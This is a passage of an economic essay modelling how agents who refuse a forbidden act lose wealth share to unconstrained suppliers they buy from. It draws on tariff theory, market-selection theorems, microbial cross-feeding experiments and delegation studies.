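New sellers entering the market can limit the total damage by steadily lowering the markup, much as falling returns would. Ignoring conversion, if a 1 percent markup shrinks by a twentieth each year, a constrained share that starts at 90 percent levels off near 74 percent.

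The incentive to convert is strongest when constrained agents hold nearly all the wealth. With a constrained share of 90 percent and a markup of 1 percent, the suppliers' wealth grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the buyers', because the suppliers collect the markup from customers who together hold nine times their wealth. At a constrained share of 50 percent, the difference is only 2 points.

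Agents who give up the constraint add competition, which lowers the price, but their wealth no longer counts toward the constrained share. Suppose agents with 5 percent of all wealth convert and the extra competition halves the markup to 0.5 percent. The constrained share drops at once from 90 percent to 85 and then declines more slowly than before. The lower markup takes about 11 years to make up for the initial loss, though that loss matters less if the converts still share the constrained agents' other aims.

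### Cartels, taxes and boycotts

Constrained agents could try to lower the price by acting together. They could form a cartel and agree on a maximum price and how much to buy. Or an authority could tax each purchase and return the revenue to all constrained agents, whether or not they buy. The next table gives an example of such a tax, in which the most valuable order is worth 10 to its buyer and each further order is worth 0.04 less. The cheapest order costs a supplier 4 to fill, and each further order costs 0.04 more.

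| Tax per order | Orders | Suppliers receive | Buyers pay | Buyers' total gain, including the refund | Suppliers' total gain | Buyers' portion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 7 | 7 | 112.5 | 112.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 6 | 8 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 9 | 112.5 | 12.5 | 90% |
| 6 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | – |

This is the optimal-tariff argument from trade theory. A tax reduces orders, so suppliers no longer fill the ones that cost them the most, and the price they receive falls. The refund more than makes up for the higher price buyers pay, as long as the tax isn't too large. Buyers gain the most from a tax of 2. A tax of 4 leaves them exactly as well off as they would be with no tax, but it cuts the suppliers' gain by almost 90 percent. A tax of 6 ends all trade, so it has the same effect as a boycott.

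Constrained agents with 90 percent of all wealth would choose a different tax depending on whether they care about their wealth or their share. At the most profitable tax, they keep only 75 percent of the surplus, so buying reduces their share. At a tax of 4, they keep 90 percent and their share is the same as under a boycott. A slightly higher tax would raise their share.

Economists compared these options in 2022, when European governments were considering how to reduce Russia's income from energy. VoxEU's *The simple economics of a tariff on Russian energy imports* argued that the case for a tariff depended on how much Russia needed Europe as a customer. It argued that Europe's dependence on the fuel was not a reason to avoid a tariff, because people who needed the fuel could still buy it and the government could return the revenue to them. *Cutting Putin's Energy Rent* (2022) explains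 that the burden of a tax falls mainly on whichever side has worse alternatives. If suppliers have spare capacity and constant costs, they already sell at cost, so a tax cannot push their price lower.

A boycott is usually a more expensive way to hurt a supplier than forcing down the price it receives. *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (2022) estimated that if importers bought 20 percent less, Russia would lose 62 million dollars a day in the first year. If they bought at a 20 percent discount instead, Russia would lose 152 million a day and the importers would gain. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, said a tariff would give Russia a reason to keep selling to the West, so it would probably not hurry to build new routes to other customers.

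A boycott also doesn't stop the constrained agents' share from falling if unconstrained agents use the act for themselves. In the model of continuing trade, constrained agents with 90 percent of all wealth would lose share just as fast under a boycott as under a cartel that held the price to 1.2 percent. With the cartel, however, their wealth would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year.

All three remedies need most buyers to cooperate, but reward those who don't. Under a tax of 2, suppliers receive 6 and buyers pay 8, so a secret sale at 7 benefits both parties, and the buyer still collects the refund. A cartel that places 50 orders at a price of 6 has the same problem, because some members left without an order would gladly pay 7. During a boycott, a defector can choose among idle suppliers and pay little more than cost. The suppliers could also organise, which would return the two groups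 to Nash's bargaining problem. *Optimal tariff versus optimal sanction* (Gros, 2022) starts from a market where both sides have power, because Gazprom has a monopoly on Russian gas exports but few other outlets for its gas.

A rule against performing the act permits all three remedies, but a rule against profiting from it may forbid collecting the tax revenue. Whoever does collect the revenue gains a reason to keep the trade going. The medieval Church is a cautionary example because, according to Koyama, it had an incentive to use its moral authority to recover part of the lenders' monopoly profits through restitution and donations.

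### If one buyer abstains, will another buy?

People often object that if one buyer abstains, somebody else will buy instead. Kaufmann and colleagues show that this is partly true even in a huge market. When one person buys less, the price falls very slightly, but so many others respond that their extra purchases offset part of the reduction. The size of the offset depends on how strongly demand responds to price compared with how strongly supply does. In the untaxed market described above, the two respond equally, so giving up one order reduces the total by half an order. The offset is complete if capacity is fixed, and there is none if suppliers can expand at constant cost.

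In a survey of 2,000 American consumers, 54 percent expected a change in their own consumption to change total consumption by the same amount, and 38 percent expected it to change the total by less.

However, the objection concerns the number of acts, and an agent worried about its group's share needs to know how the suppliers' profits change. Suppose suppliers can fill exactly 75 orders and one buyer withdraws an order. The price must fall from 7 to 6.96 before someone else takes the free place. The suppliers still perform 75 acts, but they earn 0.04 less on each. The total loss of 3 equals the entire markup on one order, and that money goes to the other buyers, who are also constrained agents.

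The objection holds for both the number of acts and the suppliers' profits only if other buyers are waiting who would pay the same price. If suppliers have spare capacity and the price equals their cost, each order a buyer withdraws prevents one act but doesn't reduce the suppliers' profits.

The same reasoning affects the choice of policy. If an authority caps total purchases, anyone who abstains merely frees a permit for another buyer. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore conclude that a tax is better than a cap in a closed market.

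### Research, ownership and limits on the money

Research into substitutes doesn't require buyers to keep an agreement once the substitute exists, but it is hard to fund. If suppliers can do the work for 1 percent and the substitute costs 1.2 percent, they can always undercut its inventor, who may never sell anything. Constrained agents with 90 units of wealth would still save a total of 0.72 units a year if the price fell from 2 percent to 1.2 percent. An agent that holds only one of those units would save 0.008, so it would do better to let others fund the research. A joint fund or a prize could solve this problem.

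Agents can do research under almost any moral constraint, provided that the research doesn't involve the forbidden act. They may still disagree about whether the result is really different from that act. The medieval Church, for example, considered usury a sin of intention, and Koyama notes that a permitted form of contract still counted as usury if the lender intended it as such.

Constrained agents could recover some of the markup by owning part of the suppliers. If they owned half of the suppliers' stock, they would receive half of the profits, which would have the same effect on their share of wealth as halving the markup. But the price of the stock would already include the markup investors expect. If investors expect a supplier to earn a markup of 1 a year indefinitely and discount the future at 5 percent, the markup adds 20 to the value of the firm. Constrained agents would have to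 pay the unconstrained owners 10 up front for half of it. Ownership therefore increases constrained agents' share of wealth only if they invest before others expect the markup, or fund new suppliers.

Buyers can invest in the firms that sell the product without agreeing to act together, because each investor profits from its own stake. However, an agent that owned many shares and bought little of the product would prefer a high price, so it would be an unreliable member of a buyers' cartel. Owning shares is also the remedy most likely to violate a buyer's moral constraint. An owner with a controlling stake decides whether the firm performs the prohibited act, which is hard to distinguish from performing it. A small nonvoting stake is easier to defend, although many constrained agents might refuse that too.

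Finally, buyers could limit what suppliers do with their earnings, for example by requiring them to spend the markup on consumption or give it away. The constraint permits this, but a supplier that already spends 2 a year on luxuries could pay for them with the restricted money and invest 2 from its other income. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover the supplier's whole budget, and buyers would need to inspect its accounts. Suppliers would probably charge more to accept the limit, so a buyer who defected by imposing no conditions could get a lower price.

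Controlling something that suppliers need in order to grow may be more effective than a promise about money. Hammerstein and Noë describe the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which feeds luminous bacteria in exchange for light that hides its silhouette from below. The squid expels 90 to 95 percent of the bacteria every day. Buyers who owned the machines their suppliers ran on could set a similar limit, but they would have to do it by refusing to rent out more machines, because clearing the existing ones would mean erasing minds themselves.

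## Whether suppliers' profits turn into lasting growth

The growth equations assumed that both groups reinvest everything they gain. If suppliers spend part of their markup on luxuries, only the rest can compound, so the rule that compares the buyers' portion of the surplus (b) with the constrained share of wealth (x) needs a correction.

Suppose buyers reinvest all of their gain and suppliers reinvest only a fraction m of theirs. A surplus of S then adds bS to the constrained agents' wealth and m(1 − b)S to the suppliers' wealth, so buying raises the constrained share if

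b / (b + m(1 − b)) > x

With an even split of the gains and a constrained share of 80 percent, the break-even value of m is 25 percent. Suppose buyers start with 80 units, suppliers start with 20, and each group gains 5. If suppliers keep 1.25 of their gain, they end with 21.25 against the buyers' 85, so the buyers' share is still 80 percent. If buyers also spend part of their gain, m is the suppliers' reinvestment rate divided by the buyers' rate. If both groups save half of their gains, m is 1, and the result again depends on how b compares with x.

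If suppliers gain only by selling, the constrained share eventually settles at the level given by the left side of the inequality. At an even split, this is 50 percent if suppliers reinvest everything and 80 percent if they reinvest a quarter. Suppliers' growth is harder to limit if they also perform the act for themselves. With a surplus of 2 percent a year and a markup of 1 percent, the constrained share then settles at two thirds if suppliers reinvest a quarter of all they gain from the act, but declines towards zero if they reinvest half or more.

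Rich people save a lot. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025) cites evidence that the wealthiest 1 percent of American households have raised their saving rate since the 1980s from about 43 percent of disposable income to over 54 percent, while everyone else's has fallen. If suppliers saved 54 percent of their gains and buyers saved everything, an even split would favour any constrained group with less than 65 percent of all wealth. But these are average rates, and m is the share of an extra dollar of profit that a supplier saves. The same paper notes that wealthy households spend little of any extra income, so m could be much closer to 1 for a supplier that is already rich.

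### Buying tools and buying pleasures

So far, the buyers have bought something that makes them richer, such as research they can sell. They might instead buy entertainment, which they enjoy but which leaves them with less money.

Suppose constrained agents with 90 of the economy's 100 units spend 6 on entertainment that costs unconstrained suppliers 4 to produce. The buyers end with 84 and the suppliers with 12, so the constrained share falls to 87.5 percent. In the opening example, where the same payment bought work worth 10, the share fell only to 88.7 percent.

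How much of this fall outsourcing caused depends on what the buyers would otherwise have done with the money. If they had saved it, their share would have stayed at 90 percent. If they had bought permitted entertainment from other constrained agents at the same cost and price, the group would have ended with 86 units and a share of 89.6 percent. In that case, most of the fall comes from paying outsiders, and only a little from consuming entertainment.

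The rule for a single trade still works for entertainment if v is the amount of wealth the purchase saves. Suppose the only permitted show that is equally enjoyable costs 9, and its producers sell it at cost. Buying the forbidden show for 6 instead saves the buyers 3 and gives the suppliers 2, so b is 60 percent. Although the purchase saves the buyers money, it lowers their share if they hold more than 60 percent of all wealth.

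Suppliers also have alternatives. If a supplier's machines are fully booked and could have earned a profit of 1.50 on permitted work, a markup of 2 makes it only 0.50 richer than that work would have, so a boycott would take very little from it.

### Which traders keep their wealth

The economic theory of who ends up with the money in a competitive market began as a theory about reinvestment. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace it to Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that firms survive by making profits, whatever their reasoning or motives. Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, arguing that those that don't will lose their resources to those that do. Alchian's version was weaker. He wrote that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf", meaning that a firm only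 has to beat its actual rivals.

Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson later modelled firms that pay for expansion out of their own earnings. If prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology, the firms that maximise profit grow fastest and eventually dominate. Two later results that Blume and Easley review make this less certain. Dutta and Radner found that a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out so much that its reserves can never exceed a certain level, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. In their own earlier work, Blume and Easley let prices change as firms grew. Which firms were most profitable then depended on who held the capital, and inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones. Something similar could happen to suppliers of a forbidden act, whose profits depend on how much wealth their customers still have.

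Theoretical papers on investors define survival in different ways. In *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), a trader vanishes if its consumption falls towards zero in the long run, and otherwise survives. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) uses the trader's share of all consumption instead. *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition* (Zhitlukhin, 2019) requires that the trader's share of wealth never fall below some positive level. All three standards are so low that a constrained group whose share of wealth fell from 90 percent to 1 percent and stayed there would count as a survivor.

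*The Market Organism* gives each trader a survival index:

survival index = log β − belief error

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader puts on satisfaction next period relative to the same satisfaction now. The belief error measures how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when they match. Any trader with a lower index than another trader vanishes.

For example, suppose a fair coin decides each period which of two assets pays off. One trader knows that the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95. Another believes that heads has a 60 percent chance but has a discount factor of 0.98. Their indexes are about −0.051 and −0.041, so the second trader eventually owns everything despite being wrong about the coin. Beliefs alone determine the outcome only when traders are equally patient, the case Sandroni (2000) analysed in *Do Markets Favor Agents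 able to Make Accurate Predictions*.

The index has no term for how much a trader earns, because the theorem assumes complete markets, in which people can trade claims today on every possible future event. A supplier in such a market could sell claims on all its future markups, so they would count as part of its wealth from the start. The markups would make it richer once, and after that only patience and beliefs would change anyone's share. Outsourcing could still cost the constrained agents something, but it would not make the suppliers' wealth grow permanently faster.

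Real suppliers probably couldn't sell such claims on all their future income, especially if constrained agents own most of the wealth and refuse to buy them. The suppliers would have to fund their growth from profits, as in Nelson and Winter's model, and a high return could keep compounding. The selection theorem would also no longer apply, because markets would be incomplete. Blume and Easley proved that survival in such markets can depend on tastes as well as patience and beliefs. In one of their examples, overoptimistic traders bid up asset prices until the rational traders prefer to consume more and save less, which is the right choice by their own standards but ruins them.

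Massari lists several conditions for this result besides complete markets, including a limit on the economy's total income. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) found in *Market Selection* that the result holds if either total income or people's relative aversion to risk is bounded, and that it can't be extended much further. Muraviev finds that in a growing economy the less risk-averse agent survives, other things being equal. Dindo (2017) showed in *Survival in Speculative Markets* that with a more flexible description of people's preferences, even in complete markets, the trader with the best beliefs can vanish or several types can survive together.

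According to Borovicka, an agent survives if prices move in its favour when its share becomes small, so that its wealth starts growing faster than the total. Constrained agents would meet this condition if the markup fell far enough as their share of the market shrank. They would not meet it if the markup were fixed and suppliers got as much from the act as their customers do.

None of these theorems gives a time frame. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* points out that an investor with slightly wrong beliefs who competes with one who learns the truth will eventually vanish, but may keep a large share of the market for some time first.

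### Saving more than the suppliers do

The survival index suggests that constrained agents could make up for the markup by saving more, which no moral constraint rules out. Dindo explains that in the simplest version of the theory, the discount factor is the fraction of wealth a trader saves, and the accuracy of the trader's beliefs determines the average return. A trader can therefore make up for a poor return by saving more.

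Let d be the difference between the fraction of their wealth that suppliers consume each year and the fraction that buyers consume. If both groups otherwise gain equally from the act, adding d to the earlier growth equation gives a yearly change in the constrained share of

x(1 − x)d − x(p − k)

If d is larger than the markup, the share settles at 1 − (p − k)/d. Otherwise it declines towards zero. The table shows the final share.

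| Markup | Buyers consume 1 point less | 2 points less | 5 points less | 10 points less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 80% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 1% | 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |

Constrained agents can avoid extinction with modest thrift, but keeping a large majority of all wealth takes much more. With a markup of 1 percent, constrained agents who want to keep 90 percent of all wealth must consume 10 percentage points less of their wealth each year than the suppliers do. Since consumption can't be negative, this is possible only if the suppliers consume at least 10 percent of theirs. Such high consumption is conceivable because, when constrained agents hold 90 percent, the markup alone brings the suppliers 9 percent of their wealth a year, but they would have to spend at least as much as the markup brings in.

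Saving also has an advantage over a cartel or a boycott, because an agent keeps what it saves. It gives up whatever it would have enjoyed by spending more, although an agent that mainly wants to influence the distant future might save almost everything anyway.

Constrained agents can't outsave suppliers who save everything. An agent that wants only to grow, which Carlsmith calls a "locust", would save this way, and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. If the suppliers are locusts, d cannot be above zero. Even if the constrained agents also consume nothing, d only reaches zero, and they still lose share at the full rate of the markup.

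An agent may only need to match such a rival's savings for a time. If the resources within reach are finite, the competition for them ends once they all have secure owners, and an agent that postponed everything it valued can then start enjoying its share. But if the competition never ends, the agent saves forever and never gets anything it was saving for.

### What suppliers learn and what buyers lose

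Filling an order gives a supplier practice, and often some of the customer's knowledge, so trade can make it more capable even if it spends all its profits on luxuries. If experience lowers the cost of the work in the opening example from 4 to 3 while the price stays at 6, the markup rises from 2 to 3. The supplier's gain from doing the same work for itself also rises, from 6 to 7, and it keeps this improvement even if its customers later stop buying.

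Some suppliers go on to compete with their customers. *Learning by Supplying and Competition Threat* (Chen, Naghavi and Peng, 2021) mentions that Samsung developed its own microwave ovens after manufacturing for General Electric, and that Acer's own notebooks harmed its business relationship with Dell. The paper also cites research finding that firms in the mobile handset industry gained more technical ability the longer and more extensively they had worked as suppliers.

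In Chen and colleagues' model, a firm in a rich country hires a supplier in a poorer one to make a specialised part, and has to share some of its technology with the supplier. The two bargain over the profits. The supplier can then reverse-engineer the finished product and sell its own version, and doing so costs a more capable supplier less.

A weak supplier can't afford to copy the product of the firm it sells to, so the firm keeps its monopoly. If the supplier is moderately capable, the firm produces more than it otherwise would, which lowers the price until entering the market isn't worthwhile for the supplier. If the supplier is very capable, keeping it out would cost too much, so the firm accepts the competition and collects royalties. Keeping a supplier out also costs more when the part it sells contains more of the knowledge behind the product.

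Constrained agents could use the same defences, with some difficulty. Royalties require someone to enforce the patent. A firm that distrusts its supplier can usually consider making the part itself, but a constrained agent has ruled that out. It can still divide the work so that no supplier learns much about the final product, or buy only work that reveals little. In the opening case, however, the suppliers run short-lived copies to solve the customers' problems, and the customers would find it hard to avoid describing those problems to them.

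Buyers can also become dependent on outside suppliers. As they order more from them, the producers of permitted substitutes lose customers, and those producers' skills and equipment deteriorate. Suppose a substitute that once cost 1.2 percent of the user's wealth a year would cost 1.8 percent after decades of neglect, while the forbidden work still costs suppliers 1 percent. Buyers won't pay more than the substitute costs, so the highest possible markup rises from 0.2 to 0.8 percent of wealth, and the constrained share can decline four times as fast. One buyer's order does little to keep the substitute's producers in business, so each buyer has reason to take the cheaper product and leave it to others to support those producers.

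Firms sometimes teach several suppliers to avoid depending on one. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Blalock and Gertner in which foreign companies made their technology widely available to local suppliers, so more suppliers entered the market and prices fell. Constrained agents who did this would pay a lower markup, but they would also train more agents to perform the act they object to.

### What could stop the growth

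Taxes could stop the suppliers from pulling ahead indefinitely. Suppose an authority taxes all wealth at 1 percent a year and divides the revenue equally among all agents, of whom 90 percent are constrained. With a markup of 1 percent, the constrained share of wealth would settle at 45 percent instead of declining towards zero, because the suppliers would pay more tax as they grew richer. This would be more complicated if suppliers could copy themselves, since they could run extra copies to collect more of the payments.

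Other policies can have a similar effect, sometimes unintentionally. In some models of growth, the most patient households eventually own all the capital. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, analyse an economy in which new people keep arriving with no wealth. They find that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can result in less patient people also owning some capital.

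A government could also confiscate the suppliers' wealth, and fear of this alone might make them spend or hide their profits. Medieval rulers found it easier to tax their moneylenders instead. But many agents that refuse to erase minds would presumably also refuse to steal. By the time these agents became willing to confiscate the wealth, the suppliers might be rich enough to protect themselves.

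Fixed resources do not necessarily prevent suppliers from increasing their share of wealth. If all wealth were land in fixed supply, total wealth could not compound, but suppliers could still use their markup to buy land from their customers. The share would stop changing only if the customers refused to sell or the suppliers had no savings. Many of the selection theorems assume that total income is bounded, and one type of trader can still end up with everything. Patience also matters when resources run down. Borissov and Pakhnin (2016), in *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, find that if exhaustible resources are privately owned, the discount factor of the most patient agents determines the economy's long-run growth rate.

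The simplest limit on suppliers' growth is their own consumption, but this limit can weaken over time. Suppose half the suppliers' wealth belongs to agents who spend their whole markup and half to agents who reinvest all of theirs, so m starts at 50 percent. If the savers' wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster, after 50 years they will own 92 percent of the suppliers' wealth, and m will have risen to the same level without any supplier changing its habits.

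Among humans, inheritance interrupts this process. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) model an economy in which some people die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random, which prevents the most patient from ending up with everything. An AI supplier that expands by copying itself would avoid this interruption, because every copy would start exactly as patient as the original.

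## Microbes that trade nutrients: a test of how exchange sets population shares

Some microbes grow only if other microbes supply a nutrient they can't make. Making these nutrients uses up food and energy. A cell that gets more of what it needs divides sooner and so produces more offspring. Researchers can count how many microbes of each kind result.

Microbes have no moral constraints, prices or intentions. A strain that lacks the gene for making a nutrient resembles a constrained agent only in that it never makes the nutrient itself, however large the gain. Cells leak or pump nutrients into the surrounding liquid, where any cell can absorb them. A strain's share of the population is its share of the number of cells, since cells own nothing like wealth.

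### More cells but a smaller share

*An Economic Framework of Microbial Trade* (Tasoff, Mee and Wang, 2015) applies general equilibrium theory to microbes. Economists use this theory to work out what everyone in a market will produce, exchange and consume. It assumes that people maximise their utility, which nobody can observe directly. In the microbial version, utility is the growth rate, which researchers can measure in a laboratory.

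In the simplest case, there are two species, and each cell turns one unit of sugar per period into two nutrients, A and B. Both species need both nutrients, so the scarcer one limits growth. A cell of the first species can make either 2 units of A or 1 of B, and a cell of the second can make either 1 of A or 2 of B. A cell that makes both in equal amounts gets two thirds of a unit of each. If the species are equally numerous and each makes only the nutrient it is better at making, they produce one unit of each nutrient per cell, or 50 percent more.

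Each species exports a fixed fraction of what it makes rather than trading at a price. Exporting also makes it harder to take the same nutrient back from the shared pool, because a cell that exports 70 percent keeps only 3 of every 10 units it absorbs. The model calculates how fast each species grows, updates their numbers and repeats until both grow at the same rate.

In the model, a species that exports more always ends up with a smaller share of the population. As exports rise, the whole community at first grows faster because the partner gets more of the nutrients it lacks, but too much export slows that growth.

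Tasoff and colleagues tested this with two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One couldn't make the amino acid phenylalanine and the other couldn't make arginine, so neither could grow alone without supplements. They made the first strain export more arginine by making the gene for a molecular pump more active, and left its partner unchanged. With a small increase in export, the first strain's share of the population fell from 73 percent to 59 percent, but its numbers after 24 hours rose from 140 million cells to 380 million.

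By these figures, the partner grew from about 50 million cells to 260 million. The exporting strain therefore accounted for just over half of the additional cells, less than its original 73 percent of the population, so its share fell. This is the earlier rule for a single trade, with cells in place of wealth. The experiment shows that a real change in the terms of exchange can make both sides more numerous while one loses share. The figures are averages of only three cultures over one day. When the researchers increased export further, growth peaked and then declined, while the exporter's fraction kept falling.

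The model also suggests that a constraint can be useful. Cells that can make both nutrients may spend some sugar on the one they make badly, because this helps their own growth even though it slows the community's. In an example where each species is 100 times better at making one nutrient than the other, removing the weaker ability from both species raised the community's maximum growth rate by about 30 percent. Tasoff and colleagues compare losing the ability to making a commitment. Refusing to do certain work might similarly help a trading economy grow if others are far better at that work, although this doesn't determine who gains share.

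### Why some mixtures are stable

According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided their relative abilities differ. But gaining from trade doesn't ensure survival. In the model of *Paradoxes in Leaky Microbial Trade*, two types of cell make nutrients that leak from one to the other, and each cell adjusts its output to maximise its own growth. If one type is better at making both nutrients, exchange helps both types, but the better one always grows faster, so the other's share shrinks towards zero.

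Two types that exchange nutrients can coexist if each is better at making one of the nutrients. Many combinations of abilities lead to a stable mixture that grows faster than either type could alone, whereas without exchange the two types would coexist only if their growth rates were identical. Even with exchange, a type that is much worse at making one nutrient and only slightly better at making the other may die out.

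This result is worrying for constrained agents, because their suppliers can do the forbidden work and may be just as good at everything else. In a world like this model, constrained agents would survive only if they were better than their suppliers at something both groups need. They can fare better in a market, because suppliers who sell at cost don't outgrow their customers, even if the suppliers can do more.

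If both types specialise completely, it is easy to calculate the stable mixture. Let n be the second type's share of the population. Each cell of the first type makes q₁ units of A, and each cell of the second makes q₂ units of B. Both types use A and B in equal amounts and almost nothing goes to waste, so the total output of each must be the same:

(1 − n)q₁ = nq₂, which gives n = q₁ / (q₁ + q₂)

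If the second type becomes rarer than this, B runs short. Cells of the second type still contain more B than their partners do, so they grow faster until the balance returns.

The formula also implies that a type becomes rarer as it gets better at its own job. The table shows the effect of raising q₂ while q₁ stays at 1.

| Output per cell of the second type (q₂) | Second type's share | Output of each nutrient per cell in the whole population |
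|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.91 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.95 |

All the cells grow faster, but it takes fewer cells of the more productive type to supply the rest. *Paradoxes in Leaky Microbial Trade* also simulated a population spread over many small patches, using these four values of q₂. Each more productive mutant replaced its ancestors, even though its type then made up a smaller fraction of the population. If suppliers of forbidden work were like these cells, competing to be more efficient would reduce their own share.

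In another calculation, one type sets the output of both to maximise its own immediate growth. It ends up with a larger share, but both types grow more slowly. If the two types start with equal numbers, the controlling type at first has more cells than it would have had without control, but it has fewer once its numbers have grown about 1,400-fold. A buyers' cartel that restricts trade to protect its members' share faces a similar choice between a larger share and faster growth.

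Experiments confirm that mutual need can keep population shares stable. In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding* (2016), Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues combined two yeast strains at starting ratios that spanned eight orders of magnitude. One strain needed tryptophan and supplied leucine, and the other did the reverse. When the liquid contained very little of either amino acid, the ratio quickly moved to about one to one, although populations that started too small or too unbalanced died out. When both amino acids were plentiful, the strain that grew about 7.5 percent faster drove the other out.

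Trade can therefore stabilise the shares of two groups if each depends on what the other supplies. In the earlier growth model, constrained agents likewise kept a stable share of wealth when suppliers gained only by selling to them. Suppliers who profit just as much from performing the act for themselves can grow without partners, like the yeast in the rich liquid.

### How a partner can take more and give less

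More efficient production and more generous export can both reduce a type's share, but selection affects them differently. In a well-mixed culture, a cell's access to its partner's nutrient doesn't depend on how much it supplies in return. Tasoff and colleagues note that a mutant that exported nothing but was otherwise identical to one of the trading species could therefore invade.

It can be hard to tell whether a change in one microbe helps its partner. *Disentangling strictly self-serving mutations from win-win mutations in a mutualistic microbial community* (Hart, Pineda and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which nine yeast communities grew for about 100 generations. One strain released hypoxanthine, which the other needed, and the second strain released lysine, which the first needed. Some cells of the first strain gained an extra copy of a chromosome, which made them better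 at absorbing scarce lysine. Each of these cells also released more hypoxanthine, so the mutation seemed to benefit both strains.

The extra chromosome had made the cells larger, so each also used more lysine. The cells still released the same amount of hypoxanthine per unit of lysine consumed, which Hart and colleagues call the exchange ratio, and the partner strain grew no faster. Similarly, a cell that supplies less than its ancestors isn't necessarily cheating, because it may also consume less.

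A different mutation did help both strains. *Pleiotropic mutations can rapidly evolve to directly benefit self and cooperative partner* (Hart, Chen and Shou, 2021) reports that it improved the exchange ratio by a factor of about 1.6 and made the partner grow about 21 percent faster. The community's growth rate is roughly the geometric mean of the two strains' exchange ratios, so it was expected to rise by a factor of the square root of 1.6, or about 26 percent. Mutations in the same gene also appeared when the first strain grew alone with little lysine, so the benefit to the partner was a side effect of a change that helped the mutant.

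Neither yeast mutation harmed the partner, but the same kind of selection can favour exploitation. In *Asymmetric metabolic adaptations undermine stability in microbial syntrophy*, Ye, Yang and Bai (2025) studied two *E. coli* strains. One needed lysine and supplied arginine, and the other needed arginine and supplied lysine. The cultures reached about two lysine-dependent cells for every arginine-dependent cell within four days, even when either strain started with a 100 to 1 majority.

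This ratio didn't last. Over 25 days, or about 35 generations, the lysine-dependent strain evolved to supply less arginine and use more lysine per cell. Its share of the population increased, but the partnership was collapsing, and by the end six of the eight cultures were much less dense than the other two. A stable ratio can therefore become unstable once the partners evolve.

Exploitation is less likely to succeed if cells keep the same neighbours for many generations, because a cell that stops supplying its neighbours eventually loses what they supplied. Some animals can also choose better partners. Constrained agents could likewise keep long-term suppliers and replace those that give poor value. They should judge value by what they receive per unit paid, since a supplier that delivers more may simply charge more.

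### Agents that bargain, save and learn

At some nutrient levels in the experiment by Hoek and colleagues, one yeast strain was more abundant with its partner than alone, while the other was less abundant. Microbes can't refuse a bad trade, but an agent in the second strain's position would stop trading or demand better terms. Bargaining would also change the stable ratio between the two sides, which would depend on how they split the surplus as well as how much each could produce.

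Prices also make it risky to apply the result about efficient producers to wealth. When a type of cell becomes rare because it is very productive, its cells still grow only as fast as their partners. By contrast, a rare supplier of an essential service might charge a high price and become far richer than its customers. Suppliers' share of wealth could then grow even as their share of the population shrank, unless competition forced them to pass on their lower costs.

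Stored resources make trading partners less dependent on each other. Yeast cells can store some lysine, but Hart and colleagues could exhaust these reserves by starving the cells for three to five hours. A supplier with enough savings could survive for years without its customers, and might use that time to take over their business.

The greatest threat to a stable ratio is that one partner evolves to grow without the other. Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, paired a strain of *E. coli* that needed the amino acid isoleucine with one that needed methionine. Under normal conditions, both strains were still present after about 80 generations. The researchers also exposed 48 cultures to high salt and another 48 to a toxic chemical. All 96 declined sharply, but 37 of the cultures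 exposed to salt and 41 of those exposed to the chemical recovered. In every recovered culture, only the strain that had needed isoleucine survived, and it could now grow without its partner.

Population shares can also change when one type gets better at making its partner's nutrient without matching the partner's ability. In a simulation from *Paradoxes in Leaky Microbial Trade*, one type went from 20 percent of its partner's ability to about 63 percent. It spread and gained share, but the total population shrank because its cells no longer specialised completely.

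Unconstrained suppliers can learn to do any of their customers' work, while constrained agents have ruled out learning the forbidden act. But the surviving bacteria in the experiment by Melero-Jiménez and colleagues didn't recover their missing gene either. They had mutations in other genes that apparently let them make isoleucine in a different way, much as constrained agents might develop a permitted substitute. Before the stress, the surviving strain had been about 2.5 times as numerous as its partner, which probably gave it more chances to acquire a useful mutation. A large constrained majority might have a similar advantage in finding a substitute, if enough of its members paid for the research.

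## Experiments in which buyers choose who does the wrong

Unlike microbes, which absorb nutrients regardless of which cell released them, human buyers can choose a supplier for what it is willing to do. If they prefer the agents with the fewest scruples, they may pay suppliers who lack other scruples besides the one that stood in the buyers' way, and who care little about anything else the buyers value.

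Economists have studied such choices in laboratory experiments with real money and small but real harms. Most of these experiments test whether people will pay others to behave badly, or will join in when others do.

### Hiring an agent to be selfish

Employers usually hire someone who can do a job better or more cheaply than they can. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) proposed in *Self-Interest through Delegation* that employers may also hire someone to avoid direct responsibility for a selfish act. In their three experiments, participants called principals repeatedly either chose how much money to share with a passive recipient or hired agents to choose for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, often close to nothing.

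Dividing a sum of money takes no special skill, so an agent has little to sell except its willingness to give less away. A client who can change agents between rounds can get this without asking for it. Suppose one agent gives recipients 30% of the money and another gives them nothing. Each starts with 50 clients, and in every round a tenth of the generous agent's remaining clients notice that they could keep more money and switch. After 12 rounds the generous agent has 14 clients left, although no client has had to decide that recipients should get nothing.

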